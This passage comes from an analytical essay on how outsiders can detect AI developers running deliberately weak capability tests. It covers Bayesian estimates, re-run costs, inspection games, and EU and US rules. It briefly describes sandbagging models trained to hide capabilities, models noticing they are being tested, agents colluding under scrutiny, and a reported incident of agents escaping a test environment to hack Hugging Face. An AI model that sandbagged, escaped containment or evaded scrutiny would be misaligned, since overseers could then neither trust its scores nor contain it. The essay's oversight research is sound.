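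1 / (*m* + 1)

If four outside teams re-ran a developer's test and all five teams were equally skilled, an honest developer would get the lowest score one time in five by chance. Reducing that to one time in 20 would take 19 outside teams. A developer that gets the lowest score may also be bad at testing rather than dishonest.

### Launch tests and safety tests

A developer wants high scores when it launches a product. If it allowed ten attempts and used compaction in its launch tests but did neither in the safety test, it can't say it didn't know about those methods.

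OpenAI's "Pro" settings, which use extra computation in parallel to get better answers, are a real example of such a difference, though not of bad faith. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, it published scores such as 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. But its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a blog post from that month, criticises the omission. Its authors had noticed the same problem with GPT-5.2 Pro after they accidentally spent $6,000 running it on a biology benchmark, where it did much better than they expected.

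They later added a correction, because Pro is probably the same model with a scaffold around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms this for GPT-5 and calls the ordinary version's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro's, which is why OpenAI didn't rerun those evaluations. Relying on those results is reasonable when testing whether a model produces forbidden content, but less so when testing capability, because extra computation can raise the score.

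OpenAI seems to accept the distinction. In the discussion below the post, one of its authors quotes another passage from the GPT-5 card, where OpenAI says it did run its biology tests on Pro because the model was near the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) likewise promises separate tests where the Pro setting could materially change the risks. One would expect a company trying to stay below a threshold to test less when a model came near it. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also ran the biology tests on GPT-5.4 Pro.

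The launch score may also be unusually high. *DCAS* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that every fine-tuned model it tested did worse in at least one scaffold the model hadn't been trained on. A developer that uses the training scaffold for launch scores and a neutral one for safety tests can therefore get lower safety-test scores without intending to.

Outsiders can deal with this by running the safety tasks in the launch set-up. Suppose the model in the invented log entry then captured 19 flags, and dated files showed that the product team had this set-up before 4 March. The developer's best innocent explanation would be that the product team never told the safety team about it, which does happen in large companies.

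### Traces of a choice

**Runs left out of the log.** The full record of the invented test lists 1.2 million tokens of trial runs, enough for about ten attempts of average length. If a trial with compaction captured a flag that the logged run missed, somebody at the company probably knew that compaction helped. There are good reasons to leave runs out, such as a crash or a leaked answer, but exclusions for these reasons should remove low scores as well as high ones. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes pre-registration for AI evaluations. A developer that registered its exclusion rules before testing would be much easier to believe.

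*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts weak elicitation for less capable models, as long as the developer does the full test well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. An honest developer should therefore put more effort into testing as its scores approach the threshold, and cutting from ten attempts per task to one would be suspicious. The cut could still be innocent if newer models take on longer tasks and each attempt costs more.

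AI Lab Watch reports that Anthropic once planned ten attempts at each AI research task, because a model that succeeds one time in ten could probably be improved easily. Anthropic later allowed only one attempt. The earlier plan shows that the company knew the argument for ten, but it doesn't show why the company changed its mind. Google DeepMind, by contrast, first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. A company trying to hide the capability would be unlikely to have recalculated the score this way.

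One possible sign of a deliberately weak test is that the developer left known failures unfixed. Anyone who read the transcripts of the invented test would have seen the five refusals and the 17 runs that hit the token limit. The developer may have run out of time to fix them, or wanted to keep the test comparable with earlier ones. Checking which faults the same developer did fix can help distinguish these reasons from deliberate weakening. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 coding tasks that GPT-5.2 repeatedly failed and found that 59.4% were flawed. Some required function names that the prompt never gave. If a developer investigates failures this carefully when it wants a high score but never when it wants a low one, it should explain the difference.

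Gaps that always favour the developer are weak evidence of deliberately weak testing. A stronger re-run seldom lowers a score, so an honest developer's gaps will nearly all point the same way. The size of the gaps is more informative. If competent re-runs add two points on ordinary coding tasks and 20 on hacking tasks near a threshold, general incompetence doesn't explain the difference, though hacking tasks may need more tokens. Outsiders also have to choose the tests at random to establish a pattern. AI Lab Watch's examples can't establish one, because it calls them "cherry-picked".

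A developer could weaken a test by training the model to fail it. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to hide particular capabilities unless the user gave a password, and to aim for specific scores. Such models have legitimate research uses. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained some to see which techniques would reveal the hidden capabilities. But a developer would struggle to explain why it had used one in a safety test, much as Volkswagen struggled to explain its emissions-test software.

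Messages and testimony from the people who chose the test settings may show why they chose them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a 2025 Financial Times investigation, reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing and o3 only days. It also reports that OpenAI had promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse but had done so only with older, less capable models, and that it tested checkpoints, which are versions saved before training ends. A former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster.

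*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the cuts. Their accounts are fairly good evidence that OpenAI rushed its testing, but not that anyone wanted low scores, since a company racing its competitors would cut testing time whether that raised or lowered its scores. Showing intent would require a witness or message establishing that whoever set the testing budget expected a larger one to raise the score and kept it small for that reason.

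### How far a gap should move an estimate

Outsiders can combine such evidence using Bayes' rule. The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose outsiders initially think there is a 5% chance that a developer weakens its tests on purpose. They re-run its tests to the dated standard and count a gap whenever the score rises by some agreed amount. They expect gaps in 40% of an honest developer's tests and 80% of a dishonest one's.

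Each gap is twice as likely if the developer is dishonest (80/40), and each test without a gap is a third as likely (20/60). If the tests are independent, *g* gaps in *n* tests give

odds of dishonesty afterwards = odds before × 2^*g* × (1/3)^(*n* − *g*)

One gap changes the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises the estimate from 5% to 9.5%. The table shows the effect of more tests and of a different starting estimate.

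| Gaps found | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 test | 2% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 5 in 10 tests | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 8 in 10 tests | 22% | 60% | 88% |
| 10 in 10 tests | 91% | 98% | 99.6% |

Finding five gaps in ten tests almost clears the developer, because an honest developer would average four. With eight gaps, the conclusion depends heavily on how suspicious the outsiders already were.

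The 98% in the last row is right only if the gaps have separate causes. Suppose that one developer in five, honest or not, has a fault in its standard scaffold that causes a gap in every test. Among the rest, honest developers have gaps in 25% of tests and dishonest ones in 75%. The overall rates are still 40% and 80% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75). But the chance of ten gaps in ten tests is 20% for an honest developer and 24.5% for a dishonest one, so finding all ten raises the estimated chance that a developer is dishonest only from 5% to 6%. Broken tasks in a shared benchmark could have the same effect on several developers at once.

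Outsiders can avoid this problem by repairing the shared fault and recounting the tests with gaps. If eight of the ten still have gaps, at the same rates of 25% and 75%, the estimate rises to 97%. If only three do, it falls below 0.1%. However, a developer that wanted to weaken all its tests might do it through a single shared setting. The fault would then be more common among dishonest developers, and outsiders would learn more from the reason for choosing the setting than from another ten re-runs.

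A message that gives the reason can therefore be strong evidence. Suppose investigators would find an apparently incriminating message at one in ten dishonest developers and, through misreading, at one in 500 honest ones. Finding one would multiply the odds of dishonesty by 50, raising the estimated probability from 9.5% after a single gap to 84%. If they found none, the estimate would fall only to 8.7%, because most dishonest developers wouldn't have left such a message.

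### Dropping the question of intent

A regulator could avoid most of this with a strict rule, which penalises any developer whose test falls short of the required elicitation, whatever the reason. A fault-based rule penalises only developers that meant to mislead or, in a broader version, also those that were careless by the standard that applied when they ran the test.

A strict rule is much easier to enforce than one that makes liability depend on what people knew. If it required ten attempts, a version without refusals and a repeat of every run cut off by a limit, the invented test would fail on all three, and the regulator could show this from the record and transcripts alone. A strict rule also removes the developer's incentive to leave transcripts unread to avoid liability.

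Somebody would have to write the standard, because a regulator couldn't simply hold developers to their own promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. They thought the commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them, partly because important actions were qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate".

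AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* would be a better starting point. Its checklist covers baselines, pilot studies, tools, prompting techniques and fixing obvious failures. But AISI wrote it for its own researchers. AISI also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more creative parts as evolving norms, which are hard to turn into rules.

The main objection to a strict rule is that it penalises honest mistakes. If the rule sets a maximum gap, a careful team could break it by overlooking one technique. It might also discourage candour, because Anthropic's 2024 disclosure and Google DeepMind's recalculation would both become admissions of a violation. If the rule lists steps instead, developers may do only those steps, for example by making exactly ten attempts with the simplest scaffold that qualifies. The list would also become outdated quickly,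 since newer models can use much larger token budgets.

A regulator could reduce these problems by requiring any developer whose test fell short to repeat it properly and apply the stronger safeguards until it had. The developer would pay a fine only if the regulator could show carelessness or intent. An honest developer would still lose time and might have to delay a launch, which would give it some reason to test beyond the minimum.

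## How many tests must be re-run, and what would it cost?

A rule that makes developers repeat inadequate tests works only if somebody checks enough tests. The price of a re-run limits how many an outsider can check. The number it needs to check depends on how many tests are weak, how likely it is to recognise a weak one, and what the developer gains by running weak tests.

### The price of one demanding re-run

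AISI's capture-the-flag suite is a reasonable model for a stronger re-run, with its 71 tasks, five trajectories per task and cap of 50 million tokens. If every trajectory reached the cap, the total would be

71 × 5 × 50 million = 17.75 billion tokens

Anthropic's *Pricing* gave the rates below for its Claude models in November 2026. The rates for Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 17.75 billion tokens, all input | All output | Mostly cached |
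|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $71,000 | $355,000 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $142,000 | $710,000 | $17,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $177,500 | $887,500 | $34,600 |

The last column is the most realistic. An agent re-reads its history at nearly every step, and developers charge much less for text that their servers have recently processed and cached. For Opus 5.5, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $4. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its agents, which look for faults in benchmark tasks, typically read 100,000 to 600,000 tokens per task from the cache and only a few tens of thousands at the higher rate for new text. The column assumes 95% cached input, 4% new input and 1% output.

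Actual bills are in the same range. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run and never as much as $60. At those prices, 355 runs would cost about $3,550, and less than $21,300 at most. These figures are for models released up to November 2025, and many of the runs probably ended well below the limit. Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* cites an AISI paper for a longer run, in which Claude Opus 4.6 used 100 million tokens and cost about $80. At that rate, 355 runs that all reached the 50-million-token limit would use 17.75 billion tokens and cost about $14,200.

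The run took about ten hours. At the same speed, 355 runs of 50 million tokens would take a day and a half with 50 running at once, so computing time needn't delay a release much.

An unreleased model has no list price, and the developer may be able to run it for less than a list price would suggest. The token cap may need to rise, since AISI found that the latest models scored even higher with 100 million tokens or more. Doubling the cap doubles every figure in the table.

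Re-running the invented test would be far cheaper. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, with 200,000 tokens per attempt, would use 80 million tokens and cost between $320 and $1,600 at Opus 5.5's prices without caching. Computing costs would hardly justify the developer's decision to make only one attempt.

### Staff time

The people who re-run the tests would probably cost more than the tokens. The Frontier Model Forum wants them to know both AI and the risk being tested, so hacking tests would need a cybersecurity specialist and biological weapons tests would need a biologist. Published figures for these specialists' pay, or for the secure facilities some of them would need, are hard to find.

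*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pilot of a different kind of audit, which checks how well a developer's staff understand their work. The pilot's 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours from the auditors (about 45 per audit) and 150 from the developer's staff, not counting onboarding. Those audits are mainly meetings, so a re-run that involves building a scaffold would probably take longer. The 160 hours that Taylor and colleagues gave their sandbagging testers may be a closer estimate. At an assumed $150 an hour, 160 hours would cost $24,000. With $10,500 for tokens, a demanding re-run would cost about $35,000, not counting any secure facilities.

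An outsider can estimate the token cost in advance. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which audits claims that models have improved themselves, calculates its budget from the number of problems, attempts and model versions, and the average length of an answer. Its three main audits cost $1,465, while pilots costing $2 in total exposed four of the seven ways its measurements could go wrong. An outsider should also try a few tasks first, because a faulty scaffold could waste the whole budget.

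### The chance of catching a weak test

Suppose a developer has logged *w* weak tests. An outsider re-runs each test with probability *q*, and a re-run of a weak test reveals the fault with probability *d*, which depends on the number of tasks and the outsider's skill. The outsider catches any given weak test with probability *qd* and misses it with probability 1 − *qd*. The chance of catching at least one is

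1 − (1 − *qd*)^*w*

With *q* = 0.2, *d* = 0.7 and *w* = 3, this is 1 − 0.86³, or about 36%. The table keeps *d* at 0.7 and also shows what share of tests the outsider would have to re-run to raise that probability.

| Weak tests in the log | Chance of catching at least one if *q* = 0.2 | Share to re-run for a 50% chance | Share to re-run for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 71% | Impossible |
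| 3 | 36% | 29% | 77% |
| 10 | 78% | 10% | 29% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer that habitually tests badly and poor at catching one that weakens a single important test. Even if the outsider re-ran everything, it would fail to detect the weakening 30% of the time.

If three tests in a log of 50 are weak, about 15 re-runs give a 50% chance of catching at least one of them, and about 38 give a 90% chance. At $35,000 per re-run, these would cost roughly $525,000 and $1.3 million. The 38 re-runs would also take about 6,000 hours of skilled work, and people to do it may be harder to find than the money.

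The formula assumes that the outsider draws each test independently and that its chance of success on one test doesn't depend on its success on another. The second assumption is often wrong. If the developer weakened every test in the same way, an outsider whose methods don't expose that weakness will miss it every time. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the outsider's methods work on all the weak tests and a 30% chance that they work on none. The chance of catching at least one weak test in ten re-runs then falls from 78% to 62%, and no number of re-runs can raise it above 70%. Using several outside teams with different methods would help.

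*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar formula to data-protection audits. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls, and spots the fault 80% of the time when inspecting a faulty control, has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. The book concludes that better detection and targeting matter more than extra auditors, partly because automated checks cost almost nothing. That argument is weaker for capability tests, because better elicitation takes skilled work. Raising *d* from 0.7 to 1 would also increase *qd* by less than half, while re-running every test instead of one in five would increase it fivefold.

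### Random or targeted selection

An outsider with a limited budget will want to re-run the most suspicious tests. The Frontier Model Forum's criteria favour results that are surprising, safety-critical or near a threshold. Low scores from tests run with few tokens also deserve attention, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, according to AISI.

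Suppose ten of the 50 tests meet such criteria, including two of the three weak ones, and the outsider can afford about ten re-runs. The table compares three ways of using those re-runs, again with *d* = 0.7. In the last column, the developer knows the criteria and has made sure that none of the three weak tests meets them.

| Selection | Two weak tests meet the criteria | No weak test meets them |
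|---|---|---|
| Every test has a 20% chance | 36% | 36% |
| All ten suspicious tests, no others | 91% | 0% |
| Suspicious tests have a 60% chance, others 10% | 69% | 20% |

Targeting works very well until the developer learns how to avoid it. The mixed method gives up some of targeting's advantage to guard against this. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for catching AI agents that collude, because agents might learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

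A test's budget is a better criterion for choosing what to re-run than its distance from the threshold, provided that the outsider compares the budget with what the current model can use. A developer can avoid re-runs of near-threshold results by testing even more weakly, but to avoid re-runs of low-budget tests it has to raise the budget. It could waste the extra tokens, though a re-run with an equal budget might expose that.

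Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. Cost makes this more likely. A multiple-choice biology test takes few tokens and no practice network, so an outsider could re-run dozens for the price of one long hacking test and report an impressive total.

### Why the draw comes after the log entry

If the developer knows beforehand which tests the outsider will re-run, it can do those properly and weaken the rest. So the outsider should choose only after the developer has logged the result and committed to the files. Neither side should control the selection, so each could commit to a random number before the test and reveal it afterwards. The sum of the two numbers would decide whether the test is re-run.

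A fixed annual quota creates another problem, because the developer can count how many re-runs have been used. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a game devised by Dresher, in which an inspector must spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods while the other side keeps track of them.

A small example shows why counting helps. Suppose there are two tests and the outsider can afford one re-run, which always detects a weak test. The developer can weaken at most one test. It gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the outsider catches it. The outsider re-runs the first test with probability *p*. If the developer weakens that test, its average gain is

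(1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

If the developer waits instead, it can safely weaken the second test whenever the outsider has already used its re-run, so its average gain is *p*. The outsider does best by setting *p* = 1/3, which makes the two average gains equal, but the developer still gains 1/3 on average. If the developer couldn't see whether the first test had been re-run, the outsider could re-run either test with equal probability and reduce the average gain to zero.

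A developer that supplies the model files will usually know about each re-run. It can't use that knowledge to predict the next one if the outsider selects each log entry independently, with the same probability. The number of re-runs will then vary from year to year, so the outsider needs money in reserve. With 50 entries in a year and a 20% chance for each, the total will usually be between five and 15.

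### When the threat of a re-run is enough

Re-runs can also discourage weak tests that they would never have caught. In the simplest model, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also uses, a company complies if

gain from not complying < chance of detection × (penalty + other losses)

Suppose a weak test lets a developer release a model a month early, which is worth $50 million. With one weak test and *qd* = 0.14, the penalty and other losses must exceed $357 million to deter this. If the developer has to weaken three tests to stay below the threshold, detection is more likely and $137 million is enough. If the outsider re-runs every test, $71 million is enough even for one weak test.

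This reasoning depends on detection leading to a penalty. A higher score on a re-run doesn't prove intent, and if a regulator could punish only one detected case in ten, the $357 million would become $3.57 billion. A strict rule avoids much of this difficulty. So does making the developer withdraw the model until it has tested it properly, because that takes away some of the gain. A developer that has already used the early launch to win customers or raise money will still keep part of it.

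A developer close to running out of money may not care about a fine it could never pay. The manager who sets the test budget may be rewarded for launching on time and may leave before anyone discovers that the tests were weak. A developer that tests badly through carelessness hasn't weighed the risk of a fine.

Outside evaluators have incentives too. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. An evaluator that reports an embarrassing gap may not be invited back, so it could overlook faults it has the skill to find. Having the regulator choose and pay the evaluator would help.

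### Bigger penalties can mean fewer inspections

The simple model treats the rate of re-runs as fixed. In an inspection game, the outsider also decides whether a re-run is worth its cost. Suppose it costs *c*, and catching a weak test is worth *B* to the outsider. If the developer weakens a share *x* of its tests, a re-run pays for itself when *x* × *d* × *B* is greater than *c*. If the developer gains *G* from a weak test and loses *F* when caught, weak testing pays when *q* × *d* × *F* is less than *G*. The two sides settle where neither gains by changing:

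*x* = *c* / (*dB*) and *q* = *G* / (*dF*)

With *c* = $35,000, *B* = $500,000 and *d* = 0.7, the developer weakens 10% of its tests. If *G* is $50 million and the penalty *F* is $500 million, the outsider re-runs about 14% of them. Doubling *F* halves the re-run rate to 7%, but the developer still weakens 10% of its tests, because *F* doesn't appear in the formula for *x*. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties". It reports that higher punishments did reduce inspection in laboratory experiments, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. Fines are therefore probably more useful than the formula suggests, though a regulator that raises them may be tempted to cut its inspections.

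The outsider can avoid this by fixing the rate of re-runs in advance. In *Audit Games* (2013), a hospital checking whether staff misuse health records commits to an inspection plan, and a would-be offender responds to it. The hospital does better this way than in any equilibrium without commitment. In the example above, a rule requiring re-runs of 15% of tests would make weak testing unprofitable, provided that the outsider kept following it after years of finding nothing.

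### A stricter pass mark

A regulator might instead demand a wider safety margin, hoping to need fewer re-runs. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) examines when this works. In its model, someone who wants to pass a test can secretly falsify the test's inputs, at a cost that rises with the amount of falsification. The main example is a car maker that cheats on emissions tests.

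If cheating is expensive enough, the best test has a pass mark stricter than the real standard, so that disguising a non-compliant car is never worth the expense. Some compliant cars also miss this pass mark, and their makers cheat a little to reach it. The regulator wants them to, because then all the compliant cars pass and no others do.

This transfers badly to capability tests. Suppose the regulator lowered the limit in the invented test from 16 flags to ten. An honest developer whose model captured 12 might have to weaken its test to pass, while a dishonest one whose model could capture 19 would just make fewer attempts, which costs nothing and saves tokens. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when falsification takes little effort or money, and that when it takes none, a test can provide useful information only if falsification can be detected.

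In their model, detecting cheating also lets the regulator discount a result in proportion to the cheating. Counting uninformative failures as possible successes would have a similar effect on every log entry, whether or not an outsider sampled it. Re-runs would still be needed for weaknesses that don't show up as uninformative failures in the transcripts, such as a badly worded prompt.

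## What do laws, agreements and company policies require today?

A regulator can commit to a rate of re-runs only if a rule allows it or someone it appoints to test the model. The European Union has such a rule. In the United States, outside testers still depend mostly on what developers agree to.

Four things matter when applying each law, agreement or company policy to the invented log entry: whether it sets a standard for elicitation, whether it requires the developer to record the test's budget, whether it allows an outsider to re-run the test, and what happens if the record is false.

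### Europe's elicitation standard

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose this risk. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Developers don't have to sign it, but as Stelling and colleagues explain, signing is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

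An appendix to the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The methods it mentions include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and extra computation. The elicitation effort must at least match what the attackers in the risk scenario could realistically manage, and the test set-up must match how people are expected to use the model.

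The hypothetical test would probably fail this standard because the model refused tasks, ran without compaction and got only one attempt at each task. The developer might reply that "state of the art" doesn't specify a number, and that the attacker it has in mind is too unskilled to use a better scaffold. Someone would then have to work out what a competent team could have done on 4 March.

The Code is less exact about budgets. It requires that evaluators have enough computing power for long runs and re-runs, and that the developer's report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models, describe the resources they had. A developer could write a fair description without saying how many tokens were used on each attempt.

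The report also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which may be more useful. In the invented test, 22 of the 40 runs ended in a refusal or at the token limit. The chance that five transcripts picked at random include none of those 22 is

C(18, 5) / C(40, 5) = 8,568 / 658,008

or about 1.3%. An official who read all five would almost certainly see that something had gone wrong, provided that the developer really did pick them at random.

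The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These evaluators run their own tests and don't have to repeat the logged ones.

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office test a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if the developer's documents don't settle whether it has complied or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Office can demand access through the developer's service or by other technical means, including source code. This would allow all three kinds of re-run, as long as the model file still exists. The Code's record-keeping duties cover only documents, so if a developer had deleted release candidate 4, the Office might be unable to re-run the tests on it.

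The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently breaks these rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access. The Act gave the Commission this power from August 2026. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. With the 14% chance of detection from the earlier example, the average loss would be $84 million, more than the $50 million gained by launching a month early. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though, so the real deterrent is weaker.

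### Published promises in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and uses third parties, but the law sets no standard for how good the elicitation has to be, leaving that to the developer. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the law's main duties, a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice in what it discloses about a new model.

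Developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, these reports must disclose any involvement by outside evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Large developers must also send a state office a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These duties don't require a developer to report that it allowed only one attempt per task, or to explain why.

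The ban on false statements is more promising. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The word "misleading" matters because every line above the conclusion in the invented entry could be true. But the ban covers only statements. A conclusion in a published safety report clearly counts as one, while the same conclusion kept in an internal log may not.

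The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), another law firm. A competent team that missed an obscure technique would be safe. Both conditions must hold, so a developer that weakened its test on purpose would fail on good faith. A careless developer could believe its own result and still be liable, because running one attempt and ignoring 17 cut-off runs may not have been reasonable. The law is therefore close to the broader kind of fault-based rule, in which a regulator doesn't have to prove intent.

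The law's penalty is small. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, and say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the chance of detection is 14%, a $1 million fine costs the developer $140,000 on average. The law also protects whistleblowers, which may do more than the fine to expose a deliberately weak test.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring records that would support re-runs. Developers would have had to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. This requirement covered information about the tests but not the model's weights. The governor and legislature then reworked the Act to follow California's approach. It takes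 effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The replication clause is better treated as an example for drafting future rules than as a current duty.

Two California bills from 2025 concerned evaluators. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This could have rewarded developers for choosing a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill, in the form described here, set a standard for elicitation.

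### A voluntary accord, and what a broken promise can cost

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledges are voluntary, and those NPR describes set no minimum effort for capability tests.

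| Instrument | Elicitation standard | Record of the budget | Re-run by outsiders | False record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | State of the art, under the Code | General description of resources, plus sample transcripts | The AI Office may test the model or appoint experts | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | Only if the developer agrees | Up to $1 million per violation, with a good-faith exception |
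| White House accord | None reported | None reported | Outside assessment of safety practices; no reported right to re-run a test | No penalty in the accord itself |

A company can be sued for breaking a voluntary promise. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that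 every major AI lab has identified.

The case concerns containment and monitoring, not weak capability tests, and no court has ruled on it. But if the argument succeeds, it might also be used against a developer that publicly promises rigorous testing and then runs only one attempt per task. Having to give up profits would deter developers much more than a $1 million fine.

The suit also suggests that the records are hard to get. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the allegation is right, even an investigator with legal powers could wait a long time for 40 transcripts and a token count.

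### What the companies' own frameworks promise

California's law enforces whatever a developer has written in its framework, so the wording matters a great deal. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks in December 2025. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, the one of the four parts scored that covers thresholds and how to measure them. A developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion in that part would have scored only 39%, less than it would have scored by doing the same in any other part.

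These scores measure the commitments in companies' frameworks, and a company may test better or worse than its framework requires. The scores are also based on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them.

The leading developers make similar promises about elicitation. OpenAI promises to test a version of its model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds currently available. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic committed to testing models without their safety training and to considering what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind says it seeks to give a model appropriate scaffolding, so that the tests also reflect the systems people will probably build with that model.

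The invented test would break OpenAI's promise on refusals and probably its promise on scaffolds. Under Google DeepMind's wording, a developer could argue that a standard agent loop was "appropriate". None of these three promises specifies a number of attempts or tokens, so a developer could keep all of them and still set a low budget.

Developers can also change their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate adaptation if the changes aren't logged. Internal auditors might notice if a safety team stopped doing what it used to do, but seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving them.

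### Which audits allow for a dishonest developer?

Auditors can check the claims in a developer's framework with more or less trust in the company, and Brundage and colleagues describe this range with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Level 1 is the recommended baseline for advanced AI generally. At Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organisation.

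At levels 3 and 4, which aren't feasible yet, auditors take less and less for granted. Only level 4 fully accounts for the possibility that a developer is deceiving them, for instance by running a deliberately weak test.

This is less of a problem for re-runs than it sounds. An outsider who captures 19 flags with the committed file has refuted the logged conclusion at any level. Level 4 matters when the outsider finds nothing and wants to clear the developer, because the outsider must then know that the developer had no stronger version and left no runs out of the log.

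Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics, not just validate the methods a company has picked. Under that principle, an exact re-run could be only the first step of an audit.

### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, is insufficient. The paper gives three reasons. First, some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before any release. Second, many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Third, models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. The paper cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of a problem that arose much too early in development for a final test to have caught it.

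The argument is mostly about models that misbehave, but its first part also applies to capability tests. Someone working inside the company might at least hear about a stronger version of the model that only staff use.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November. The company said the work supports its commitments under the White House accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

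| Assessor | What it will study | Limits |
|---|---|---|
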